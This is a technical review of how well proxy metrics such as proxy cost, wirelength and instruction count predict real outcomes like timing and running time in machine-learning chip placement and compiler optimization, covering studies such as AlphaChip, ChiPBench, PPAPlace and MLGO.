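| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (meters) | Power (mW) | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,012.8 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,486.5 |
| Cadence placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −205 | −1,203.4 |
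| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −191 | −868.0 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −321.9 |

The annealed layout has the best proxy cost and the worst TNS, while the human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best TNS. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost has the worse TNS. The target clock period was 1,300 picoseconds. Judging by WNS alone, the annealed layout would need about 1,530 picoseconds and the human layout about 1,397, so the human layout could run roughly 10% faster, a difference that would matter to a customer.

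The components of the proxy cost partly explain the reversal. Both layouts have a wirelength term of 0.054, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from density (0.711 for annealing, 1.158 for the humans) and congestion (0.936 and 1.260). These two terms also make up 94% of the annealed layout's cost. The proxy penalized the human layout for crowding, yet the router finished both layouts without design-rule violations, and the human layout used 10% less wire.

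The table covers one circuit in one technology, with one layout per row. In the 2023 study, six runs of an earlier annealing program on the same circuit all had proxy costs between 0.921 and 0.931, but their TNS ranged from −472.5 to −1,880.5 nanoseconds. The result of −3,012.8 may therefore exaggerate how badly annealing usually does, though all six runs still had worse timing than the human layout.

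Proxy cost and timing also agree on some designs. For BlackParrot in the 7-nanometer technology, annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip (0.808 against 0.908) and a much better TNS (−424.8 against −1,448.6). Across all nine combinations of circuit and technology, annealing had the lower proxy cost in six and the shorter routed wires in seven, while pre-trained AlphaChip had the better TNS in six. Comparing the two methods by proxy cost would usually have shown which one gave shorter wires, but not which one gave better timing.

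### ChiPBench and the placers that minimize wirelength

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers more placers and circuits than the San Diego studies, which concern one proxy. Its benchmark, ChiPBench, runs six AI-based placers on 20 circuits, including general-purpose, graphics and neural-network processors, and takes each layout through OpenROAD, an open-source design flow, to the finished result.

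An earlier preprint of the paper compares the placers with OpenROAD's default. AutoDMP, an Nvidia placer that automatically tunes the settings of a conventional placement program, cut routed wirelength by 5%, but its TNS was 54% worse. MaskPlace, which uses reinforcement learning, had the worst macro HPWL of the group but slightly better TNS than the default. AutoDMP's result shows that even wirelength measured after routing, late in the flow, can be a poor proxy for timing. However, percentage changes in TNS can mislead when the starting value is small. A design that goes from −1 to −2 nanoseconds counts as 100% worse, although either figure may be easy to fix.

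Wang and colleagues call the placers' final results "unsatisfactory" in the conference version and point to regularity and dataflow as factors that placers often overlook. Regularity is roughly how neatly the macros line up, and dataflow is how data passes from block to block. HPWL doesn't directly measure either one, though human designers pay attention to both.

Later papers sometimes describe these results in stronger terms. *PPAPlace*, which trains a model to predict results after routing and uses it to adjust layouts, says that every AI method in ChiPBench degraded power, performance and area relative to the default. In the ChiPBench preprint, however, MaskPlace and a search method called WireMask-EA both have slightly better TNS than the default, and AutoDMP has shorter routed wires. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the benchmark. *PPAPlace* also attributes the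 degradation to the near-zero correlation between HPWL and timing, citing ChiPBench's figure of −0.08 for macro HPWL and WNS. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it. A test would require giving the same placer a better target and measuring the finished chips again.

*PPAPlace* found an average rank correlation of −0.03 between half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) and final worst negative slack (WNS) in its own runs on ten circuits, which is some independent evidence that the two are barely correlated.

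### Macro wirelength as a predictor of routed wirelength

Estimated wirelength can fail to predict even actual wirelength. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compares four variants of a diffusion-based placer on 20 circuits. Among these variants, lower macro HPWL tended to go with longer routed wirelength, with a rank correlation of −0.474 (95% confidence interval −0.692 to −0.209). HPWL measured after standard-cell placement was a moderately good predictor of routed wirelength.

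Part of the explanation may be that macro HPWL leaves out the standard cells. Packing macros tightly shortens the connections between them, but it can push the standard cells and the wires between the cells into awkward places. *EGGPlacer* tests only variants of one program, so a different family of placers might show a positive correlation.

Large circuits have more estimated wire and more routed wire than small ones, so pooling raw figures from many circuits produces a high correlation even when the proxy cannot identify the better of two layouts for the same circuit. *EGGPlacer* avoids this by dividing each figure by the average for its circuit. A high correlation between HPWL and routed wirelength is weak evidence that HPWL is a good proxy unless the study compares layouts of the same circuit or makes a similar adjustment.

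There are still good reasons to use wirelength as a target. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses models that process both images and text to improve macro layouts, argues that timing and power depend on every step after macro placement, so judging a macro placer by them would also measure the quality of the buffering, clock tree and routing. Many academic benchmarks also lack the technology files that timing analysis needs. Wirelength also affects the physical causes of delay and power consumption.

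These are good reasons for researchers to compare placement algorithms by wirelength, but they do not help an engineer who needs a fast chip. If the later steps largely determine timing, a wirelength result is weak evidence about timing. Using the same later steps for every layout, as the San Diego team did, removes much of the confusion, though a different router might still favor a different layout. *See it to Place it* itself includes full-flow results for four designs.

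### Google's reply on the correlation

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), three of AlphaChip's developers, responded to the 2023 San Diego paper in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They mainly object that the San Diego team ran AlphaChip improperly, by skipping pre-training, using too little computing power and stopping training early. In response, the later San Diego paper adds pre-training experiments, more computing power and longer training. These matters affect a comparison of placers far more than they affect the correlation between proxy cost and the finished chip, because better training lowers AlphaChip's proxy cost but could change the correlation only by producing a different kind of layout for which the relationship is different.

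Goldie and colleagues note that the overall proxy cost had a weak but positive correlation with every final metric except standard-cell area, which AlphaChip treats as a constraint and does not minimize. With only 15 layouts, though, those correlations could easily be due to chance, so they don't support either side very well.

The reply also argues that machine learning often relies on weak proxies, such as the noisy signal language models get from guessing the next word. The comparison is only partly convincing. Random noise averages out over a huge amount of training text, but more training would not correct a score that leaves out timing. An agent trained on such a score has no incentive to shorten the slowest path, however many layouts it sees.

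Another objection is that the 2023 study tested a single design in an old 45-nanometer technology, for which the weights on density and congestion probably needed adjustment. The later study moves to 7 nanometers, but it still tests only Ariane and keeps the weights at 0.5. Goldie and colleagues also cite AutoDMP's developers, who found that similar cost terms did correlate with final metrics. ChiPBench's result for AutoDMP fits that finding for wirelength but not for timing.

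### The effect of looking only at good layouts

Goldie and colleagues also object to the cutoff in the 2023 study, which counted only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. They point out that this excluded most of the layouts in the San Diego team's own main results. The later study raised the cutoff to 1.0, but its table of ten criticisms and the team's responses does not include this objection.

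A cutoff on proxy cost lowers its correlation with final wirelength. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 over all layouts, from random to excellent, and the relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere. Among layouts whose proxy costs vary only one fifth as much, the correlation drops to 0.26. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign. The proxy still rejects bad layouts, and each reduction of 0.1 in the cost still brings the same average benefit, but the scatter is now large compared with the remaining differences.

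A proxy score has some value if it can reject bad layouts. When the San Diego researchers randomly swapped macros of the same size in AlphaChip layouts of BlackParrot, the routed wirelength rose by 34% and the power by 6.5% on average. On a larger circuit, the same shuffling made the design flow fail every time. They did not report proxy costs for the shuffled layouts, but a wirelength estimate would presumably reflect a change that large.

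However, a search ends among good layouts. The nine AlphaChip runs on the 7-nanometer Ariane all ended with proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965, within the range the later study examined. An engineer choosing among these nine results, or deciding whether to train for another day, needs to know how well the proxy ranks layouts within that range. The cutoff suits these decisions, although it misrepresents how useful the proxy was earlier in the search. Correlations over the full range would help settle the matter, but the San Diego papers report only the layouts below their cutoffs, and the reply gives no coefficients for Google's own chips.

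### What deployment in Google's chips can establish

Goldie and colleagues also point to AlphaChip's use in real products. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, a version of its AI processor, 15 in TPU v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It used seven more in Axion, a general-purpose processor for its data centers. In May 2020, Google ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts by their final metrics without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip ranked above one commercial placer on 13 blocks, below it on 4 and tied with it on 3. It ranked above another on 15, below it on 1 and tied with it on 4.

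This is better evidence about AlphaChip than any proxy score, because the engineers judged final metrics on modern chips. Google also has commercial reasons not to put poor layouts into its processors. According to the reply, the team had to work for a long time before the TPU designers trusted its layouts, even after the metrics favored them. The evidence comes from the company that built the tool, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the blocks are proprietary. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that optimizing the proxy is useless.

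The reply's count of layouts that Google adopted is much weaker evidence that the proxy predicts timing, because people compared finished metrics before choosing a layout and the count omits the layouts they tried and rejected. Suppose a proxy carried no information about timing, and an engineer ran 20 of its layouts through the full flow and kept the fastest. If timing were normally distributed, the chosen layout would still, on average, be 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean. At the average of 3.7 hours per layout that *PPAPlace* measured, the 20 runs would take a single machine about three days.

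## Interventions: what happens when chip placers are given a better target

A weak correlation between wirelength and timing does not prove that minimizing wirelength makes chips slow. The steps after macro placement might determine the timing whatever the placer does, in which case a better target would change little. Several groups have tested this by giving a placer a different target. Most report better timing, but their baselines differ, and other groups have had mixed results with one of the earlier methods.

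### Choosing a stage of the flow to predict

A placer cannot run the whole design flow on every candidate, so a better target has to come from stopping the flow early or from predicting its result. *PPAPlace* compares several stopping points. It runs OpenROAD's built-in macro placer on ten circuits with 20 settings each, takes all 200 layouts through the full flow and records WNS along the way. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each early measurement and the final WNS.

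| Measurement | Average correlation | Range over ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing analysis before the clock tree | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing analysis after the clock tree | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing analysis after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Full flow | 1 by definition | | 3.7 |

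Static timing analysis adds up the estimated delays along each signal path. Before the clock tree was built, its estimates predicted final timing almost as poorly as wirelength did, so a target expressed in units of time is not necessarily a good one. After global routing, the estimates ranked the layouts in nearly the same order as final timing did on all ten circuits.

With 20 layouts per circuit, an individual coefficient has a standard error of about 0.23 when the two quantities are unrelated, so the negative values after the clock tree could be chance. The averages are much more reliable. All the layouts came from one placer, and the researchers have not repeated the study with another.

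### Feeding predicted timing back to the cells

*PPAPlace* uses the labels from global routing to change the objective of DREAMPlace, a widely used program that treats the positions of all macros and standard cells as continuous numbers. At each step, DREAMPlace moves the macros and cells in the direction that most reduces wirelength plus a penalty for crowding. Adding timing to this objective requires a formula that relates timing to the positions.

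A neural network supplies that formula. It reads a 64 × 64 map of the layout, showing where cells, pins and wiring demand concentrate, and a graph of which macros share nets. The researchers trained it on 500 layouts from each of ten circuits, partly by penalizing it for ranking two layouts of the same circuit in the wrong order. Every calculation from the positions to the predicted timing is differentiable, so the software can work out how a small move of each cell would change the prediction. The new objective is

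*L* = wirelength + *λ*d × density + *λ*p × (predicted WNS + predicted TNS)

with the timing terms oriented so that lower is better. DREAMPlace runs 200 steps without the timing terms, to reach a layout similar to the training examples, and then raises *λ*p gradually. A second mode, called refinement, starts from a finished layout. It moves the macros for 30 steps in the direction of better predicted timing, removes overlaps and places the standard cells again.

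The next table shows results after detailed routing on five circuits that were not in the training data. Each figure is an average ratio to Hier-RTLMP, OpenROAD's default macro placer, and a ratio below 1 means smaller timing violations.

| Method | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| DREAMPlace 4.0, with timing analysis before routing | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Re²MaP, with hand-written cost terms | 0.89 | 0.61 |
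| DREAMPlace, then refinement | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| DREAMPlace with predicted timing in its objective | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Both modes together | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The two modes together improved WNS by 22% and TNS by 51% over the default. DREAMPlace alone had the lowest HPWL of the methods tested and the worst timing. Adding predicted timing to its objective improved timing greatly while keeping routed wirelength within 3% of the default. The gain apparently came from shortening timing-critical wires rather than using less wire overall. This is good evidence that the choice of target affects timing and that later steps do not determine it alone. Re²MaP's result suggests that the better target does not have to be learned, although Re²MaP placed the standard cells differently.

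The size of the gain is less certain. WNS improved by 26% on the three test circuits with close relatives in the training set, but by 15% on the other two, both Ariane circuits, which have none. The researchers also chose *λ*p by measuring real timing on one of the test circuits. More importantly, the DREAMPlace figures come from ChiPBench's published results, in which DREAMPlace's WNS violation on one Ariane circuit is 2.90 times the default's. *See it to Place it* tested a newer version, DREAMPlace 4.3.0, on the 133-macro Ariane and found a violation 10% smaller than the default's. A wirelength placer's timing evidently depends heavily on its version and settings, so part of the apparent benefit of a better target may come from a weak baseline.

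### Over-optimizing the predictor

A learned predictor of timing is still a proxy, and optimizing it too strongly can worsen real timing. On one test circuit, raising *λ*p from 0.001 to 0.01 improved the real WNS ratio from 0.92 to 0.82, but raising it further to 0.05 worsened the ratio to 0.90. During refinement, real WNS improved from 0.82 to 0.76 over 20 steps, then began to worsen after step 22 as the layout moved away from the training examples. The true objective also rose and then fell in some of the toy environments that Karwowski and colleagues studied.

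The damage was small in this case. Allowing 50 steps instead of 30 raised the final ratio from 0.76 to 0.77. As a safeguard, the program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing, but this doesn't help when the predictor wrongly scores a layout as the best. Running global routing on a few saved layouts would be a better check, and would take about 12 minutes per layout.

The researchers also compared the predicted best direction of movement with the direction that improved timing most. For WNS, the cosine between them averaged 0.53 and was positive on all five circuits. A small step in the predicted direction therefore achieves about half the improvement of an equally small step in the best direction.

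The predictor's accuracy on new circuits is harder to judge. When the researchers trained it on nine circuits and tested it on the tenth, Kendall's coefficient ranged from 0.07 to 0.28, which corresponds to ranking 54% to 64% of pairs correctly. On the two Ariane circuits, also absent from training, the coefficients were 0.62 and 0.51. *PPAPlace* does not explain the difference. The predictor was also less accurate on layouts from OpenROAD's placer (a Spearman correlation of 0.61) than on those from DREAMPlace (0.77), which had produced its training data.

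*EGGPlacer* also measured this problem, but for temperature instead of timing. Its placer used a surrogate model to steer macros away from hot spots while also reducing wirelength. The surrogate predicted that this steering would lower the peak temperature by 1.02 °C on average, almost four times the 0.28 °C reduction measured in a thermal simulator.

### Three other changes of target

In *LaMPlace*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already trained a predictor of timing, congestion and wirelength. The predictor is a sum of powers of the distances between pairs of macros, with coefficients from a neural network. This form lets the program quickly calculate how each possible position of the next macro would change the prediction. The program places the macros one at a time, each in the available position with the best prediction. They report average improvements of 43.0% in WNS and 30.4%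 in TNS.

Later comparisons are less favorable to LaMPlace. In *PPAPlace*, its WNS on the five test circuits was 1.32 times the default's, which is worse than the default but better than the listed DREAMPlace result. In *See it to Place it*, LaMPlace had worse average WNS than DREAMPlace 4.3.0 on three of four circuits. *EGGPlacer* left LaMPlace out, reporting that its published results could not be reliably reproduced. The choice of labels may be one reason for LaMPlace's weaker results. Geng and colleagues describe running later stages such as clock tree synthesis and routing to obtain the labels, but according to *PPAPlace*, the main timing labels came from analysis before either step. That kind of analysis had a correlation of 0.05 with final WNS.

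In *CoEvoP&R*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the placement objective. Each candidate is a readable formula that combines wirelength, density, estimated routing demand and pin crowding, with rules for changing the weights as placement proceeds. DREAMPlace runs every valid formula, and a router tests a selection of them. The measurements go into an archive that informs the next round of formulas. On eight circuits, the resulting objectives shortened routed wires by 16.9% compared with DREAMPlace, and improved WNS by 0.70 nanoseconds and TNS by 912 nanoseconds. When the search had no access to the test circuit, the timing gains were 0.51 and 637 nanoseconds, or roughly 70% as large, so most of this benefit came from objectives that work on more than one circuit. The study also reran LaMPlace, which improved on DREAMPlace by an average of 0.15 nanoseconds in WNS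 and 403 nanoseconds in TNS, though TNS got worse on one circuit.

A third approach uses a quick-to-compute proxy to propose moves but accepts them based on timing analysis. *Timing-driven Detailed Placement via TimingMask-guided Path-level Optimization* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to detailed placement, which makes small adjustments to standard cells after the main placement. For cells on slow paths, the program estimates the effect of each nearby position from squared wire lengths, weighted toward connections with long delays and little slack. It samples promising positions, runs timing analysis on the results and accepts the change that most improves TNS. If the proxy is wrong, the program wastes a trial but does not accept a harmful move.

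On eight large circuits, this improved TNS by 25.3% and WNS by 21.7% over DREAMPlace 4.0's detailed placer. The proxy was still useful, since with the same budget of 20,000 timing evaluations, sampling guided by it gave 15.5% better TNS than sampling positions at random. However, the timing analysis estimates wire lengths without routing the wires, and Chen, Gao and colleagues report no results after routing. *PPAPlace* found a poor correlation for such analysis on whole macro layouts. That may not apply to small moves of a few cells, but the gains still need to be checked after routing.

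### Where wirelength still helps

Some of the trouble with wirelength comes from measuring it too early. One of the four variants behind the negative correlation in *EGGPlacer* (−0.474) was guided by a better wirelength target than macro HPWL. At each step, it estimated where the standard cells would go and moved the macros to shorten all the wires, including those to the cells. Compared with the unguided variant, its macro HPWL was 42% higher on average but its routed wires were 6% shorter, a tradeoff that minimizing macro HPWL alone would have ruled out.

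HPWL measured after standard-cell placement had a correlation of 0.660 with routed wirelength when DREAMPlace placed the cells, and 0.918 when the design flow that later routed the chip placed them. HPWL identified the best of the four variants on 8 of 20 circuits with DREAMPlace's cell placement and on 18 with the flow's own. An engineer who wants short wires can therefore use HPWL if it is measured with the cell placer that the real flow will use. These correlations are only with wirelength and do not establish that HPWL predicts timing.

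*See it to Place it* makes the strongest case for wirelength as a target. Its system, VeoPlace, shows earlier layouts and their HPWL to an image-and-text model, which suggests regions for the macros. DREAMPlace then places everything with a mild pull toward those regions. The search used only HPWL, which it reduced by 0.5% to 4.4% on eight circuits.

To see whether shorter estimated wires help the finished chip, the researchers took layouts of four other circuits through detailed routing. Compared with plain DREAMPlace, VeoPlace shortened the routed wires on three of them, by 1% to 3%, and had the best or equal-best TNS of all six methods on all four. The TNS result comes mainly from one circuit, the 133-macro Ariane, where TNS fell from 645 to 549 nanoseconds. On a second circuit, most methods met every deadline. On a third, every method had one violating pin and the same rounded TNS. On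 the fourth, every method violated the deadline at the same 259,747 pins and missed it by about 150 nanoseconds at worst, so the layout made almost no difference. Across the four circuits, a modest reduction in HPWL did not harm timing and may have helped, but the table doesn't compare HPWL with a timing target in the same search.

### The price of a more faithful label

The global-routing labels for the 5,000 training layouts in *PPAPlace* took about 63 hours to compute with 16 processes running at once. Labels from the full flow would have taken 48 days on the same machine, and with the same network they raised Kendall's coefficient only from 0.31 to 0.34. Labels from timing analysis before the clock tree would have taken 25 hours, but their coefficient was only 0.13. *PPAPlace* did not place chips with these other versions of the predictor, so the label's effect on finished timing can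 only be inferred from ranking accuracy.

*CoEvoP&R* includes a more direct test on four circuits, varying how much the search for objectives used the router. Gains are relative to DREAMPlace.

| Candidates sent to the router | Routed evaluations | GPU-hours | Reduction in routed wire | WNS gain (ns) | TNS gain (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 9.4% | 0.22 | 268 |
| A selection | 24 | 32 | 20.5% | 0.64 | 890 |
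| Every valid one | 68 | 64 | 12.0% | 0.32 | 498 |

Routing a selection of candidates took about six times as long as routing none and more than tripled the TNS gain. The last row is puzzling because more complete measurements should not make the search worse. The paper treats the drop as evidence for using the router selectively, but doesn't explain it or give margins of error for these rows.

The full flow is still worth running at the end of a search. The correlation of 0.86 for global routing came from layouts made with deliberately varied settings, and it would probably be lower among a few similar final candidates.

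## Compiler measurements: code size and instruction count against running time

A programmer can often time a compiled program within seconds, whereas a chip designer waits hours for the true score of one layout. Many researchers who apply machine learning to compilers still reward the system for a low instruction count, because the count is exact and takes under a millisecond to measure, while running time is noisy. However, the count can rise when the program gets faster.

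### Passes and their order

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. LLVM, the open-source compiler used in most of the studies below, first translates the source into an intermediate representation (IR), a simpler language that is largely independent of the processor. It then runs a series of passes over the IR. Each pass makes one kind of change that preserves the program's results, such as deleting a calculation whose result is never used. Finally, LLVM turns the IR into machine instructions.

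The order of a compiler's passes can change how quickly a program's work grows with its input. *AutoPhase* (Huang, Haj-Ali and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that divides each of *n* numbers by the length of the whole vector. The program calls a function to compute the length on every iteration of a loop, and each call reads all *n* numbers, so the work grows with *n*². If the compiler first runs the pass that moves calculations with unchanging results out of loops, the program computes the length once and the work grows only with *n*. If it first runs inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, the length calculation becomes an inner loop that the other pass can no longer move, and the work still grows with *n*².

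Compiler developers package fixed sequences of passes as standard settings, such as -O3 for speed and -Oz for small code. No fixed sequence is best for every program, and there are too many possible sequences to try them all. AutoPhase, for example, chose 45 passes per program from a space of more than 2²⁴⁷ possible sequences. Researchers therefore treat the choice as a search problem. Some systems run a new search for each program, while others use a policy trained to choose passes for programs it has not seen. Researchers also try to improve the decisions inside a single pass, such as which function calls to inline.

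### Three measurements of one loop

In a loop that repeats 1,000 times, each repetition might execute four instructions that do useful work and three that advance the counter, compare it with the limit and jump back to the start. The static instruction count, meaning the number of instructions in the file, is 7, and the executed instruction count is 7,000. A compiler pass called loop unrolling can write out the useful instructions four times and repeat the longer body only 250 times. The file then has 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 instructions, and the processor executes 250 × 19 = 4,750. The static count rises by 171% while the executed count falls by 32%, so an optimizer rewarded for a low static count would avoid unrolling this loop.

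The executed instruction count is closer to running time, but it gives slow and fast instructions the same weight. Suppose a processor completes two instructions per clock cycle when its data are in the cache, a small, fast memory beside the processor, but waits 200 cycles for each block of eight values it fetches from main memory. Reading 1,000 values from main memory then adds 125 waits, or 25,000 cycles.

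| Version | Instructions in the file | Instructions executed | Cycles, data in cache | Cycles, data in main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 7 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 28,500 |
| Unrolled by four | 19 | 4,750 | 2,375 | 27,375 |

Unrolling saves 32% of the time in one case and 4% in the other, although the executed instruction counts are the same in both cases. Real processors avoid some of the waiting by fetching data early, so the contrast is usually less extreme.

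Vector instructions can also make the instruction count misleading. One vector instruction can add four pairs of numbers, which cuts the count by three quarters, but the time falls by less if memory cannot supply the numbers fast enough. Removing a conditional jump can save time even when it raises the count. A processor guesses which way a jump will go and starts work on that path, and a wrong guess might waste 20 cycles. If half the guesses are wrong, the jump wastes 10 cycles on average, so replacing it with five extra arithmetic instructions would save time.

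### Why researchers reward the instruction count

*CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti et al., 2021) describes a Facebook toolkit for training and testing optimizers on real compilers. For LLVM, the toolkit has 124 passes and three possible rewards.

| Reward | Mean time to compute | Same on every run | Same on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of IR instructions | 0.4 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes of machine code | 98.1 ms | Yes | No |
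| Running time | 614.4 ms | No | No |

At these rates, a million evaluations take about seven minutes with the IR count and about seven days with running time. The choice also determines how many programs are available for training. CompilerGym supplies more than 1.1 million, but at its release only one suite of 23 programs and the output of a random program generator supported the running-time reward. Counting instructions requires only code that compiles, whereas timing requires a complete program and a suitable input. To keep the deterministic rewards consistent, Cummins and colleagues removed one LLVM pass after finding that its output varied because it sorted items by their memory addresses.

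Cummins and other researchers at Meta (formerly Facebook) later trained language models for a similar objective. *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a program's IR and writes a list of passes to make the code smaller. The model's passes reduced instruction counts by 3.0% relative to -Oz. A 2024 successor, the Meta Large Language Model Compiler, also targeted code size.

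More recent systems also optimize instruction count. *Compiler-R1* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to call compiler tools and choose passes, with a reward based on the reduction in IR instructions. Its largest model averaged 8.46% fewer instructions than -Oz across seven collections of programs, but only about 6% without the one collection that had a 22.44% reduction. The paper introduces the IR count as a way to improve program performance, but its evaluation metrics do not include running time. *AwareCompiler* (2025) prompts an agent to find the sequence that minimizes the total instruction count.

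*GRACE* (Pan, Zha et al., 2025) treats size and speed as separate objectives. Its search for small code reduced the IR instruction count by about 10% relative to -Oz. Its search for fast code reduced estimated clock cycles by about 27% relative to -O3, and some programs also ran measurably faster. Because these results come from different searches, they do not show whether the code with fewer instructions also runs faster.

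The learning method does not require a static reward. *Static Neural Compiler Optimization via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded reductions in running time and notes that replacing one function in the reward would make the agent minimize code size instead.

### Executed instructions and estimated cycles

Counting executed instructions avoids most of the noise and still accounts for loops. In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), running time varied by 12% on average and the executed count by 0.03%. *COFFE* (2025), a benchmark of the efficiency of generated code, found that the executed count varied by 0.005% or less over ten measurements. It also found correlations of 0.96 to 1.0 between the count and running time, and concluded that the count can replace time. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025)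 uses executed instructions to measure performance when training a model to write faster code.

COFFE's correlations are the best evidence here for a proxy, but they may not hold for compiler passes. A high correlation across programs that do very different amounts of work is weak evidence that the proxy can identify the faster of two compiled versions of one program. Pooling wirelengths from large and small circuits has the same problem.

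AlphaDev, a reinforcement-learning system that DeepMind published in 2023, wrote short sorting routines in assembly language, which corresponds closely to machine instructions. For routines without conditional jumps, the researchers rewarded shorter programs as a proxy for latency, the time a routine takes to finish. Program length is a reasonable guide for these routines because the number of instructions in the program equals the number executed. For routines with conditional jumps, a longer program may execute fewer instructions on a typical input, so the researchers rewarded measured latency instead.

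AutoPhase optimized programs that a compiler turns into circuits, using an estimated number of clock cycles as the proxy. Simulating each circuit was too slow, so Huang and colleagues used a profiler that estimated the cycles 20 times faster. They then checked the final results with the full simulation. They fixed the clock frequency, and earlier work on the same compiler had found that cycles then correspond one to one with execution time. This left little room for the proxy to diverge from running time, though running time is much harder to predict on an ordinary processor with caches.

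AutoPhase searched separately on each of nine programs and made their circuits 28% faster than -O3 did. A policy trained on 100 random programs gained 4% on the same nine. Huang and colleagues also examined which program features predicted whether a pass would help. Total instruction count was a poor predictor, because unrolling can speed up a program by adding instructions, while other passes can do so by removing them.

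### Size and running time under the same policy

*POSET-RL* (Jain, Andaluri and colleagues, 2022) measured both code size and running time for the same learned policies. Its agent chose groups of compiler passes, and its reward combined the reduction in file size with an estimate of how fast a processor would execute the instructions. Size had twice the weight of estimated speed, and the agent never received a measured running time. The paper tested two groupings of the passes, one made by hand and one derived from a graph of the order in which -Oz uses them. The table gives average changes relative to -Oz on an Intel processor, and a negative number means a larger or slower program.

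| Grouping of passes | Test programs | Reduction in size | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | SPEC 2017 | 0.12% | 7.33% |
| By hand | SPEC 2006 | −0.56% | −4.68% |
| By hand | MiBench | −1.26% | 4.13% |
| From the graph | SPEC 2017 | 6.19% | 11.99% |
| From the graph | SPEC 2006 | 4.38% | −4.19% |
| From the graph | MiBench | 1.87% | 6.00% |

The graph-based policy made the SPEC 2006 programs smaller but slower, and the policy with hand-made groups made the MiBench programs larger but faster. On SPEC 2006, switching from hand-made groups to the graph improved the size result by almost five percentage points but the time result by only half a point. Running time moved in opposite directions on SPEC 2006 and SPEC 2017, although the size results alone suggested a similar benefit on both.

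The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. On a set of SPEC programs, Jain and colleagues found that -Oz code was about 3.5% smaller than -O3 code and took 10% longer to run. A policy that beats -Oz by 12% on running time may therefore only roughly match -O3. The average for SPEC 2017 also includes two programs whose running times fell by 46% and 35%, and the table of averages has no margins of error.

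Smaller code can run faster because more of it fits in the instruction cache. *Idempotent Slices with Applications to Code-Size Reduction* (2026) tested a conventional pass that merges repeated code. Across all programs, running time changed by a statistically insignificant 0.06%, but 14 programs slowed down by 4.48% and 7 sped up by 3.39%. In one of the programs that sped up, instruction-cache misses fell from 1,163 to 600. An average near zero can hide changes that matter to users of a particular program.

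### Where code size is the figure of merit

For some software, code size is itself the objective rather than a proxy. A phone app has to download and install quickly, and the code on a boot partition, the part of storage that a device reads when it starts, has to fit in a fixed space. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network at Google to make inlining decisions that reduce code size. They chose size for this pilot project partly because it is easy to measure and free of noise. The best policy made the program it was trained on 5.94% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rules did under -Oz, and reductions on other software reached 7%.

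Google put this work into production. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, reports a 6.3% size reduction for C++ code in Fuchsia, an operating system for small devices. *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')* (Trofin) also lists Chrome on Android and a fixed-size boot partition in Google's cloud infrastructure. The slides *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* (Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, 2022) give 20% as the largest size saving at Google.

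Engineers still have to measure the size of the file that users receive. The neural network's training reward came from modules that the compiler processes separately, but a linker later combines them and may remove duplicates. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) used the size of the final linked file instead. The IR instruction count is an even less direct measure. One IR instruction can become several machine instructions or none, so an 8.46% reduction in IR instructions does not mean that an app takes up 8.46% less space.

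Magellan uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite the C++ code that makes a compiler's decisions. After a day and a half, its inlining rule produced a file 5.23% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. On more than ten production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network Google already used. The new rule readily inlines functions the program calls only once, because the compiler can then delete the original function as well as the call.

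### Attempts to optimize for speed

Trofin and colleagues expected benchmark runs to be too slow and noisy to use as a reward for speed, so they planned to use approximations. One was for register allocation, the pass that decides which values stay in the processor's few registers. Values that do not fit must be moved to memory and back, which adds load and store instructions. Google rewarded a policy for minimizing these instructions. According to Qian and Trofin, the trained policy let large data-center applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and the gain lasted for months after deployment. This is good evidence that a proxy that is quick to compute can improve real speed, because the researchers checked the gain on production software that the reward did not measure.

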